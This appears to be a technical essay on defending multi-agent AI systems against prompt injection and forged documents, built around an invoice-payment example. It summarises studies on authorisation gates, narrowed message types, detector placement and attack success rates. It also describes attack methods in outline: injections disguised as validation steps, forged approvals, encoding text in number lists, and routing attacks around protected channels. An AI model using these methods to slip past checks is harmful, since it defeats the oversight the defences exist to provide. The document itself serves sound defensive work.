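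An agent that has read the untrusted data shouldn't make this decision, because the attacker may control that agent. A person could decide instead, but people approve too much when they get many requests, as the testers did in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tries to reduce the number of requests by having the agent choose plans with fewer actions that might break the flow policy. The agent can't do this perfectly, because it doesn't know how a tool's results will be labeled until the tool has run.

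Another option is to have a separate model check what passes. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) enforces its policy in code but uses a model to decide whether sensitive records may go to an unknown recipient. This model sees only the relevant records and the proposed message, so the rest of the agent's conversation can't influence it. However, a captured agent may have written the proposed message, so the attacker's text can still reach the model. Costa and colleagues mention a similar option, in which a document becomes trusted after passing an injection detector, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

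Code can decide whether data may pass to a privileged agent when it has something reliable to compare the data with. The system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) puts an untrusted value and an expected value in the same format, then compares them without asking a model to judge the result. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a value of their choice accepted. The method doesn't work for a request such as "follow the instructions on screen", because the user hasn't said what to expect.

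Each removal of a label should cover as little as possible. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites earlier work that classifies release policies by what they release, who may release it, where and when. Each of its own releases works only once, for one actor, one destination and the exact content. A similar rule would stop the invoice firm's approval of one bank account from covering a different account entered later.

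### Narrowing the message

Untrusted data is easier to check when there is less of it. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let an exposed agent send a privileged agent only four types of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values, and choices from a list the designer has vetted.

In Jacob and colleagues' online shopping example, the exposed agent reads each product review and returns two whole numbers, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. In their bug-fixing example, the exposed agent can report the bug's file, line number and type. The privileged agent can use these facts to decide what to do next, which the dual LLM design doesn't allow. Injections stopped working in all three of their case studies. A dishonest reviewer can still get a high score for a bad product,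 and their threat model explicitly excludes false information.

They also limit the length of lists, because a long series of numbers could encode text for the privileged model to decode. They don't restrict messages from the privileged agent to the exposed one, since the exposed agent has no power over the system's actions. That is reasonable if injection is the only concern, but the Web Checker could also leak data, so the invoice firm restricts messages to it as well.

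The size of a message can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A field with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits. If the Mail Reader may report only one of 300 known suppliers, one of 90 due dates and an amount up to £50,000, specified to the penny, its report can carry about 37 bits.

| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 300 | 8.2 |
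| Due date | 90 | 6.5 |
| Amount in pence | 5,000,000 | 22.3 |
| Whole report | 135 billion | 37.0 |

A 200-token free-text report drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry up to 200 × log₂ 100,000, or about 3,300 bits. Sensible English uses only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so the practical capacity is lower, but it still leaves ample room for an account number, an instruction and a plausible excuse. A British sort code and account number have 14 digits between them, or about 46.5 bits, which is too much for one narrowed report to encode but not for two, so the program shouldn't let reports build up in a model's context.

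FIDES labels can rank data types by how much information they can carry, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer while rejecting untrusted text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it, so their results don't show how well it works.

The number of bits limits how much an attacker can communicate, but one bit can still do serious harm. If the Mail Reader's report had a field for whether the supplier's new bank details were confirmed, a false "yes" would be enough to carry out the original fraud. The designer has to consider, for each field, what would happen if an attacker chose its value.

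### A false amount in a valid field

Suppose the firm owes a supplier £4,800 and an email asks for £48,000. The amount is within the limit, has the right format and contains no instruction. The gate receives the same number whether the Mail Reader has been captured or has accurately reported a forged invoice.

To catch a false invoice, the program needs a record that the sender of the email couldn't have written. Staff create a purchase order when they buy something, before the invoice arrives. The program looks for an open order with the same supplier and amount, and stops if it doesn't find one. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* uses the same kind of comparison. An attacker can waste the firm's time with invoices that don't match, but can't make the program pay £48,000 for a £4,800 order.

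The payment tool sends money only to the account on record, so an outsider would gain nothing from the higher amount. A dishonest supplier would profit from it, and might also exploit any tolerance in the comparison. If the firm accepts differences of up to 2% to cover delivery charges, the supplier can add £96 to a £4,800 invoice unnoticed.

The comparison also fails if the order and the invoice come from the same source, for example if an agent creates purchase orders from emailed quotations. Bills without a purchase order, such as electricity bills, have to go to a person.

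### Authorising the action

A gate also has to check that whoever requested an action was entitled to request it. Safin and colleagues tested such a check in their four-agent pipeline, where the validator reviews the researcher's work before the executor acts. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, with three random seeds.

A routine that forged approvals replaced the validator to represent a captured reviewer. Independent authorisation reduced the share of unsafe actions the pipeline carried out from 100% to 0%, even though the validator remained captured and reviewed nothing.

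The authorisation had two parts. The first was a signed token, a short string that only someone with a secret key could produce. Each token worked once, for one task. The second was a policy check, in which separate code received the proposed action and the resources it would use, and decided whether to permit it. The policy check never read the documents the researcher had retrieved, so hostile text in them couldn't influence it.

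Safin and colleagues then tested each part on its own against an attacker who had the key. The token alone did no better than having no defence, because the attacker could sign forged approvals. The policy check alone blocked every unsafe action. A valid signature shows that someone with the key issued the approval, but not that the action is allowed. Tokens should still stop an attacker without the key from forging or reusing approvals, but the researchers didn't test this. The invoice firm should keep its signing key out of every agent's reach.

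The fall from 100% to 0% shows only that the software could enforce a correct policy, because the main policy was based on the same labels that the researchers used to score the tasks. They also wrote a list of permitted actions without using the labels, and it worked equally well, but they had written the tasks too. All the agents that used a model used the same one, and the test of the separate parts used a single seed.

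In a second attack, a retrieved document contained a forged approval. The attack caused no unsafe actions even without the defence, so this test provides no evidence that authorisation helps against such documents. But the validator treated the forged claim as suspicious and blocked 59.3% of safe tasks without the defence and 49.1% with it, a difference within the variation between seeds. Adding a model that removed claims of prior approval reduced the share of safe tasks blocked to 7.4%. With that model, the validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped them all.

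An approval can also become invalid after someone grants it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) examines how to keep authorisation valid when agents delegate work, retry a failed action or lose a permission. The program may retry a payment if the bank's connection fails, so the payment tool has to prevent one approval from producing two payments. The tool also has to check the supplier's status again before it pays, in case staff have suspended the supplier since the program approved its invoice.

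### Separation of duties and its cost

Accountants have long barred the person who proposes a sensitive operation from also approving it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) applied this rule to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts an action, a gate decides whether to allow it, an executor runs it and an auditor reviews the records. Jing assumed the agent was hostile and tested several versions of the system on 117 attempts to disguise a dangerous command.

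| Controls | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Rules that match the text of a command | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The last reduction came from the sandbox, not from separating the roles. The policy gate was much less effective here than the policy check in Safin and colleagues' pipeline, probably because an attacker can write the same command in many ways, such as with a different form of a file's address or in another programming language. Safin and colleagues' policy only had to consider 13 types of action, each with a stated set of resources. The payment tool is more like their system, since it accepts only a reference to an invoice.

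With the sandbox, Jing's system wrongly refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). The gate allowed work in a temporary folder but the sandbox didn't, so making their rules match might prevent many of these refusals.

Jing also instructed models to ask for approval before doing anything dangerous. On a smaller sample of disguised commands, Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. But Jing counted a command as let through if the model asked for confirmation, assuming the agent would approve its own request. The models would do better in a system where a person answered these requests.

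Jing found flaws in the approvals only by running attacks. In an early version, the gate approved a description of an action, and an attacker could then replace the file before it ran. Checking the file's exact contents just before running it raised the share of blocked attacks on the approval process from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another version accepted the same approval more than once.

Jing didn't consider agents that collude. Separating the agent that proposes a payment from the agent that approves it provides no protection if one hostile email reaches both. The invoice firm therefore uses code to approve payments and people to approve changes to bank details.

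### The invoice system's gates

The firm can now specify what may pass at each boundary.

| From → to | What may pass | What the gate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mail Reader → program | Supplier, due date, amount, and whether the email mentions new bank details; or a failure code | Every value is in range, and an open purchase order has the same supplier and amount |
| Program → Web Checker | One supplier's name | The name comes from the firm's own list |
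| Web Checker → program | "Active", "dissolved" or "not found" | The supplier is active |
| Ledger Agent → program | A reference to one supplier's record | The record belongs to the right supplier, and staff have confirmed its bank account |
| Planner → job system | One job from the fixed list | The member of staff who made the request may start that job |
| Payment Agent → payment tool | An invoice reference and a single-use approval | The invoice is unpaid, the order is still open, and the supplier's bank account is still confirmed |

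The program issues the approval after the invoice passes its checks. The payment tool takes the amount from the purchase order, so the Payment Agent can't change it.

The firm still has to endorse the bank accounts already in the supplier records. For each account, a clerk calls the supplier using the phone number in the signed contract, and a second clerk approves the result. Each endorsement applies only to that account number, and any change to the account number cancels the endorsement.

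If the attacker now sends the email about a new bank account, a captured Mail Reader can hide that the email mentions new bank details, but any payment still goes to the supplier's confirmed account. The attacker can also send hundreds of invoices that match no order, and staff will have to deal with each one that the program stops.

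## Which models to put in exposed positions, and where to place checks

The gates limit what a captured Mail Reader can do, but a language model still has to read every email. A model that resists more attacks sends fewer false reports to the gates, so staff have fewer stopped invoices to sort out. The firm therefore has to choose a model for each position and decide where an extra check, such as an injection detector, is worth adding.

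### How well current models resist injection

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows the kind of attacker and the number of attempts. Anthropic gives both in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests. One test is a benchmark built with the security firm Gray Swan, two government AI institutes and other developers. It replays 1,130 attacks that worked across several models, drawn from a competition to find injections that would cause irreversible harm, such as an unintended payment. In other tests, the attackers refine their attempts.

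PromptArmor is a security vendor, not a model developer. Its *FrontierBreach* hides attacks in office tasks, such as recommending a trading strategy for a bond portfolio.

In the table, the first four rows are from Anthropic. Claude had no added safeguards in these tests unless the table says so.

| Test | Attacker | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Replayed attacks from a competition | 15 | Opus 5: 2.0%; Muse Spark: 16.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
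| Coding | Automated, tuned on earlier models | 200 per scenario | Opus 5: 0.56% of attempts, in 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | Automated, tuned on the test scenarios | 200 per scenario | Opus 5: 0.54% of attempts, in 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browsing | Professional testers | 10 per scenario | Opus 5: 3.70% of attempts, in 11 of 129 scenarios; none with "auto mode" on |
| FrontierBreach | Attacks modelled on real ones | 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.4%; Gemini 4 Argon: 4.3%; GPT-6 Astra: 7.6%; Opus 5: 10.0% |

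Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Opus 5 failed in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts on one benchmark and in 10.0% within five attempts on another. Developers want low figures, while a security vendor benefits from high ones. The benchmarks also use different attacks and tasks, so neither figure predicts what the invoice firm would face. FrontierBreach's margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 overlap, so its results don't establish which of the two is safer.

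A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it resists adversarial inputs. In the browsing test, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. On the Gray Swan benchmark, by contrast, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, Sol, failed least often, followed by Terra (30.4%) and Luna (43.9%).

The type of task matters too. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 78.6% succeeded by the 200th attempt. For the Mail Reader, the firm needs results from agents that read documents written by strangers, and figures for indirect injection, which can be worse than those for direct injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross,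 2026) relays OpenAI's figures for the model, which are 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because nobody has attacked it properly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output from a model). Attackers' reported success rates against most of these defences had been near zero. They used attacks that repeatedly propose a text, score the result and revise it, along with a competition that drew over 500 people, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

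One defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Another, spotlighting, uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Standard attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an automated search for attacks raised the rate above 95% for both. In one successful attack, the hostile instruction was presented as a validation step that the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request didn't help, because the agent treated the hostile instruction as a step towards fulfilling it.

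Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how many resources it would take. Their 90% success rate therefore doesn't predict how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed. But it does show that a low attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of security.

Developers have since trained models against attackers that adapt. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that improves alongside the models it attacks. Training rewards the attacker when an injection works, and rewards the defenders for resisting it and finishing their task. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), the attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in one test of GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on its attacks, failed against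 only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections.

That is real progress, but GPT-5.6 Sol still failed in 33.3% of PromptArmor's cases. A model can learn to resist the attacker it trained with but remain weak against others. Anthropic's coding test has a related limitation, because the attacker practised on earlier models before attacking Opus 5.

### Why repetition matters

An attacker can send the invoice firm a hundred emails for almost nothing. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1%, that chance is about 63% for a hundred emails.

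| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the firm would need a model that fails about once in 100,000.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would have produced 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Failures tend to cluster, so an attacker who has failed many times may be facing a task or using a method that won't work.

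Clustering also makes an average misleading. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The average success rate was 0.54%, but the rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. An attacker would need about 13 attempts on average to succeed against a system like the one in that scenario. The firm can't tell from the published average whether its own system is similarly vulnerable.

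The design can limit how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests in which attackers adjusted to a model's refusals over a conversation. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25%. Someone emailing the Mail Reader can't hold such a conversation, because each email goes to a new Mail Reader with an empty context and the agent never replies.

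### Whether better models could replace structural limits

Models are improving so quickly that a firm might reasonably ask why it should restrict its agents at all. In Anthropic's browsing test, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 but only 3.70% against Opus 5. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes that result as a sign that the problem may be solved for browser agents.

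A firm doesn't need perfect security, and its human clerks fall for fraud too. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise on their target and risk detection each time they try. But structural limits reduce usefulness even when nobody is attacking. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, agents completed fewer tasks with CaMeL, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without it. If models keep improving, a firm could eventually lose more to its restrictions than to attackers.

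This argument is persuasive for work where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, such as sorting newsletters, but weaker for payments. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real conditions, zero failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Auto mode also includes a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the perfect score is partly evidence for limiting what a model can do. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

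The invoice firm also loses little by using a fixed program, because its work is routine. All these scores measure whether a model obeys hostile instructions, but a forged invoice doesn't need to contain any.

### When a cheaper model reads for a stronger one

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested whether a strong model protects a system when a weaker one does the reading. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each had to search a store of files to answer 180 two-choice questions about invented stories.

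The store contained a genuine record and one or more forged files. A careful reader could notice two flaws in each forgery: it was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked the reference line found in every genuine record. The forged material might be a correction notice, a note signed by a supposed senior archivist, or several later sources repeating the false claim. A combined set used all three. An agent made an error if it answered correctly without the forgery but gave the attacker's answer when the forgery was present.

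In Claude Code, Opus 5 could delegate to Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol could delegate to GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives the number of errors in 180 cases, with a dash where Wang and Mannby did not run a test.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker model reads for it | Second copy of the strong model reads for it | Weaker model works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
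| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 20 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Code, combined set | 1 | 75 | 0 | 136 |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | 128 | – | – |
| Claude Code, correction without the flaws | 175 | 173 | – | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 44 | 1 | 58 |
| Codex, combined set | 99 | 122 | – | – |
| Codex, correction | 172 | 180 | – | – |
| Codex, correction without the flaws | 180 | 180 | – | – |
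| Codex, repeated claim | 0 | 0 | – | – |

With the combined set, Opus 5 made one error when it read the files itself and 75 when Haiku 4.5 read them. It made none when another copy of Opus 5 read them, so delegation alone doesn't explain the errors. Delegation also caused no errors when the store contained no forgeries. Wang and Mannby found the same pattern in their own simple test program. There, the repeated claim caused errors in none of 540 cases when a strong model did the reading itself, 553 of 900 when it used a weaker sub-agent, and 11 of 540 when the sub-agent was equally strong.

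All the agents resisted explicit instructions wherever Wang and Mannby tried them, so Haiku 4.5's weakness was in judging evidence. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5, resists commands better, but this doesn't show that the new model is better at spotting a forged record.

The strong models also failed on several forgeries. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 172 of 180 forged corrections that it read directly, and Opus 5 accepted 31. When the forgeries had no flaws, Opus 5 accepted 175. Wang and Mannby's headline figure of two errors in 1,080 direct readings excludes these cases. They acknowledge that delegation causes harm only when the strong model would catch a forgery that the weaker one would miss.

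Wang and Mannby also forced the delegation, by removing Opus 5's file tools in Claude Code and by instructing Codex to delegate and checking that it had. Both products recommend sub-agents for searching many files, but the experiment doesn't show how often they would use a weaker sub-agent unless forced to.

The title overstates the result in one respect. With the combined set, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 together made 75 errors, compared with 136 for Haiku 4.5 alone, so the stronger model caught some of Haiku 4.5's errors. When Wang and Mannby repeated a measurement on the same question, the two results disagreed 13.0% of the time.

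### What a summary leaves out

In Claude Code, Wang and Mannby could read the reports that Haiku 4.5 sent to Opus 5. When Opus 5 opened the combined set itself, it noticed the missing reference line in all 180 cases. Haiku 4.5 mentioned the missing line in only 96 of its 180 reports. Opus 5 then made errors in 21 of those 96 cases and 54 of the other 84.

Losing the warning can't be the whole explanation. With the archivist's note, reports that omitted the warning led to errors only slightly more often than those that included it, and the difference could have been due to chance. Wang and Mannby suggest, but haven't directly tested, that delegation removes the occasion to check. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the combined set itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The attack also didn't work in a code repository, where an agent could check a claim with one search.

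A separate simulation isolated the effect of seeing the original record. Five strong models each received a report from another agent. When an attacker had misled that agent and the models saw only its report, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. When they also received the original record, they made no errors in 780 cases, although the reporting agents were still wrong.

Wang and Mannby then tried several checks in a real product, starting from a setup with 15 errors in 40 cases.

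| Check | Errors in 40 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| A verifier requires the sub-agent to quote the original record | 3 |
| A verifier knows only that the store may be unreliable | 1 |
| The orchestrator reads the record itself | 0 |

The samples are too small to rank the checks. The test also counted only accepted forgeries, so it doesn't measure how often a suspicious verifier would reject genuine records.

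### Judging a document without acting on it

These results conflict with the advice to keep strangers' text away from privileged agents. A decision-maker that never sees the email can't follow malicious instructions in it, but it also can't see the odd date, missing reference or unusual wording that might reveal a forgery. Letting the Payment Agent read the original email would restore this evidence but expose the firm's bank account to every injection.

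Where possible, the firm should avoid having to judge the document. For invoices, it can have the program pay only what is on the purchase order, so that an attacker gains little from a convincing email. This is also the only approach here that works when the forgery has no flaws. Opus 5 read 180 such forgeries directly and accepted nearly all of them, so showing the original to a stronger model wouldn't have helped.

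Ordinary code can also pass on signs of forgery without passing on text. The two flaws in Wang and Mannby's forgeries were a missing line and a date in the wrong order. A program could report each as a yes-or-no value, which can't carry an instruction. The program has to use data the attacker can't edit, so it should check the time the mail server received a message and ignore the date typed in the letter.

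When a judgement requires the whole document, one agent can judge the original while another acts. The judging agent runs a strong model, sees the document and any genuine records it needs for comparison, and has no tools that change anything. It can only stop an action that the other checks would have allowed. An attacker who takes control of it can remove that extra protection or block legitimate work, but can't start a payment. If the judge and the original reader see the same email, the same trick may fool both (a common-cause failure).

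The agent that reads the evidence needs good judgement, while an agent that only carries out approved steps can be simpler. It is therefore often a mistake to use the best model as the orchestrator and cheap models for the reading. A firm that uses a ready-made product should also specify which model its sub-agents run, because the product may pair a strong orchestrator with a weak reader.

The firm needs to test this judgement separately from resistance to pressure. In a simulation with 18 models, those that best resisted an unsupported claim from another agent were generally the most likely to accept a forged document (rank correlation −0.76). Opus 5 never gave up a correct answer when another agent simply contradicted it, but it gave up the correct answer in 91% of cases when given a forged document. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 28% and 26%.

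### Ranking channels by criticality

A stronger reader reduces false reports but doesn't eliminate them, so some channels will need checks. Checking every message costs money, adds delay and blocks some genuine messages. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks channels by criticality to help choose which to check first.

MESA scores each channel on eight measures. Six come from the system's diagram, such as how many of the shortest routes between agents use the channel and whether another route exists. The other two come from trial runs of ordinary tasks:

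- Remove the channel and measure how far the system's accuracy falls.
- Keep the channel but replace its messages with filler, and measure the fall again.

MESA scales each of its eight measures from 0 to 1, where higher means riskier, and averages them. It needs no examples of attacks, so a designer can use it before anyone attacks the system.

Li and colleagues tested the ranking by corrupting messages on one channel at a time in a simulated customer-service system that handled refunds, exchanges and repairs. The top 10% of channels on MESA's list accounted for 33.9% of the successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for channels chosen at random. A perfect ranking, based on the attack results themselves, would have captured 39.6%. A ranking based on the diagram alone captured 16.9%, hardly better than chance, so nearly all the benefit came from the trial runs.

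They then added a detector that checks whether a receiver's other evidence supports a message.

| Channels with the detector | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Placing the detector on the channels MESA selected gave almost as much protection as placing it on every channel. But about two-thirds of attacks got through even with every channel covered, so good placement can't make up for a weak detector.

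A fixed placement also helps an attacker who knows it, so the ranking used to choose it is worth keeping secret. In a test on three simple arrangements, the system protected two channels and the attacker corrupted three. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time when the attacker chose the highest-ranked channels, and 58.3% when the attacker avoided the protected ones. Choosing the two protected channels at random from the top four before each run raised the first rate to 12.8% and lowered the second to 47.8%.

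The results come from small open-weight models and 20 customer-service tasks in which each agent held information the others lacked. When all the agents shared the same information, as in the software and debate tasks, they could correct one another and no channel mattered as much. MESA also counts every wrong outcome equally, whether it is a delayed invoice or a stolen payment, so a firm has to add its own estimate of what each would cost.

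### Combining criticality with exposure

A channel that no attacker can reach doesn't need the first detector, even if the channel is critical. Li and colleagues grouped channels by the access an attacker would need. Corrupting messages from internal agents, such as a supervisor, did the most damage, and about 70% of these attacks succeeded in one arrangement. Messages from the customer-facing agent and the database were easier to reach, and attacks on them succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. Database messages were more dangerous than customer-facing ones because other agents accepted them as facts.

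When Li and colleagues protected the most critical channel within the attacker's reach, the attack success rate fell from 16.3% to 10.4% in a system with a central agent, but it did not fall in the ring, mesh or hybrid arrangements.

They judged exposure by the role of the agent sending the message, which can miss indirect routes. In the original invoice system, the Planner would count as internal even though a supplier's email could reach it through the Mail Reader. The tracing procedure finds such routes, so a designer can first trace each attacker's content, then rank the channels it reaches by the harm it could do there, and then choose a control.

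| | The attacker's content can reach the channel | It can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm** | Remove the channel, or narrow it and check it with code | Authorise each action and repeat the trace after any change |
| **Minor harm** | Add a detector if it blocks little genuine work | Add nothing |

Detectors belong mainly in the bottom left, or in front of an exposed agent whose output already passes through a gate. A detector that misses most attacks shouldn't be the only safeguard on a channel that can cause serious harm.

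### Models and detectors for the invoice system

The firm can now assign a model to each agent according to what it reads.

| Agent | What it reads | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mail Reader | Strangers' emails | The model that does best on the firm's own tests of injections and forged invoices |
| Web Checker | Pages from chosen registers | A model with strong results in browsing tests |
| Planner | Staff requests, which may include pasted emails | A mid-priced model that resists injection well |
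| Ledger Agent | One supplier's record | A cheaper model, once staff have cleared supplier-written text from the records |
| Payment Agent | An approved invoice reference | The cheapest model that does the job reliably |

The most critical channel runs from the Payment Agent to the payment tool. Both it and the channel from the Mail Reader to the program carry only a few fixed values, which code already checks, so a text detector on either would have no free text to examine.

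Strangers' free text now enters through emails to the Mail Reader, web pages to the Web Checker, and any emails that staff paste into requests to the Planner. The firm can run a detector at all three points, so it doesn't have to choose between them or vary where the detectors go. Flagged emails go to a member of staff, while unflagged ones get no extra trust and still have to pass the same gates as before.

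Emails about new bank details need the most careful reading, because the purchase order doesn't show where the money should go. The clerk who handles one should see the original email in a plain viewer, with the sender's address and arrival time from the mail server, before calling the supplier on the number in the contract. The Mail Reader's summary shouldn't replace the original, because it may leave out a detail that would have made the clerk suspicious.

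## How far physical defence analogies apply

Engineers often explain measures like the invoice firm's by comparing them to castles, ships and epidemics. Such a comparison helps a designer only if the physical property that makes the original defence work has a counterpart in a multi-agent system. Goldman and Arquilla (2014), in *Cyber Analogies*, prepared for US Cyber Command, caution that no historical example fits current problems perfectly and that nobody should use one alone.

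### The castle wall and zero trust

A stone castle wall works because attackers have to break it, climb it or force a gate, all of which take time and happen in view of the defenders. Meanwhile, the people inside can trust one another.

Attackers cannot force their way through software as they can through a stone wall. Betz and Stevens (2013), in *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security*, quote the analyst Martin Libicki, who wrote that "there is no forced entry in cyberspace". A destructive message can enter a system only along a path that lets such messages through. The fraudulent supplier's email takes such a path, because the firm's mail server exists to accept email from strangers. The firm could accept less email, but then it would miss invoices.

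A wall also protects best against the attacks its builders expected. Axelrod (2014), in *A Repertory of Cyber Analogies*, gives the example of Eben-Emael, Belgium's strongest fort in 1940, whose designers had prepared it for heavy attack from a distance. Seventy-seven German soldiers landed on it in gliders and within a day had taken decisive steps towards capturing its garrison of 1,200. Axelrod thinks the Belgians could easily have stopped the exposed soldiers if they had considered gliders. Trail of Bits' web filter had the same weakness, because it inspected pages, but the hostile instruction was in the web address.

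The larger problem is that nothing hinders an attacker's movement between internal systems once the perimeter has failed, as Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) observe in *Zero Trust Architecture*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their alternative is zero trust, in which defenders assume that an attacker is already inside and do not trust a request more because it comes from the organisation's own network. Software checks who is making each request and whether they are allowed what they ask for, and grants only as much access as the job needs. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the limits of trust based on network location, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

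Zero trust is a good remedy for the original invoice system, in which every agent accepted messages because they came from another agent in the system. But a firm that adopted only the identity checks could still lose the money. The Planner would have passed any such check, because it was the genuine Planner running unaltered software, and only the text in its context had changed. The Payment Agent therefore needs to check where a request's content came from as well as who sent it. Yang and colleagues note that the record of where content came from can be lost when the content is summarised or translated along the way.

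Perimeter defence, the equivalent of a wall, still has some use. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to combine it with zero trust, and NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* gives example designs developed with 24 collaborators. The firewall around the invoice firm's Web Checker is a small perimeter. It reduces the number of strangers who can write something the agent will read, though it doesn't make any page trustworthy.

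### Layers that fail together

Many castles had several walls. Attackers lost more time and men at each one, and a ladder against the outer wall did not get them over the inner one. Security engineers borrowed this idea, which they call defence in depth.

If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks. If instead a fifth of each detector's misses are the same attacks, those shared misses make up 2% of all attacks and pass through every layer. Each detector also misses about 8.2% of the remaining 98%, independently of the others, so the share that gets past all three is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³, or about 2.05%, which is about 20 times the rate when all failures are independent.

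| Number of layers | Attacks that pass if failures are unrelated | Attacks that pass if a fifth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

The shared 2% is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they have the same weakness. A fourth detector of the same kind would hardly reduce the total miss rate of 2.05%, but a fourth check that also misses 10% of attacks, for unrelated reasons, would cut it to about 0.2%.

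Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general formula for two layers, A and B:

P(both miss) = *Q*ᴀ*Q*ʙ + cov(*θ*ᴀ, *θ*ʙ)

Here *Q*ᴀ is the share of attacks that A misses on average, and *θ*ᴀ is its chance of missing one particular attack. The covariance measures how much the attacks that are hard for A to catch tend to be hard for B as well. In the two-layer row of the table, the product is 1% and the covariance adds 1.65%. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some experiments with separately written versions of a program, the covariance was much larger than the product, though using several versions was still much more reliable on average than using one. Adding layers therefore helps, but multiplying their failure rates greatly overstates how much.

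The covariance can also be negative, if each layer is strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and Strigini call a deliberate choice of this kind tailored diversity. As an invented example, let half of the attacks on the invoice firm be injections and half be forged invoices:

| Check | Injections missed | Forgeries missed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection detector 1 | 5% | 90% | 47.5% |
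| Injection detector 2 | 5% | 90% | 47.5% |
| Purchase-order match | 90% | 10% | 50% |

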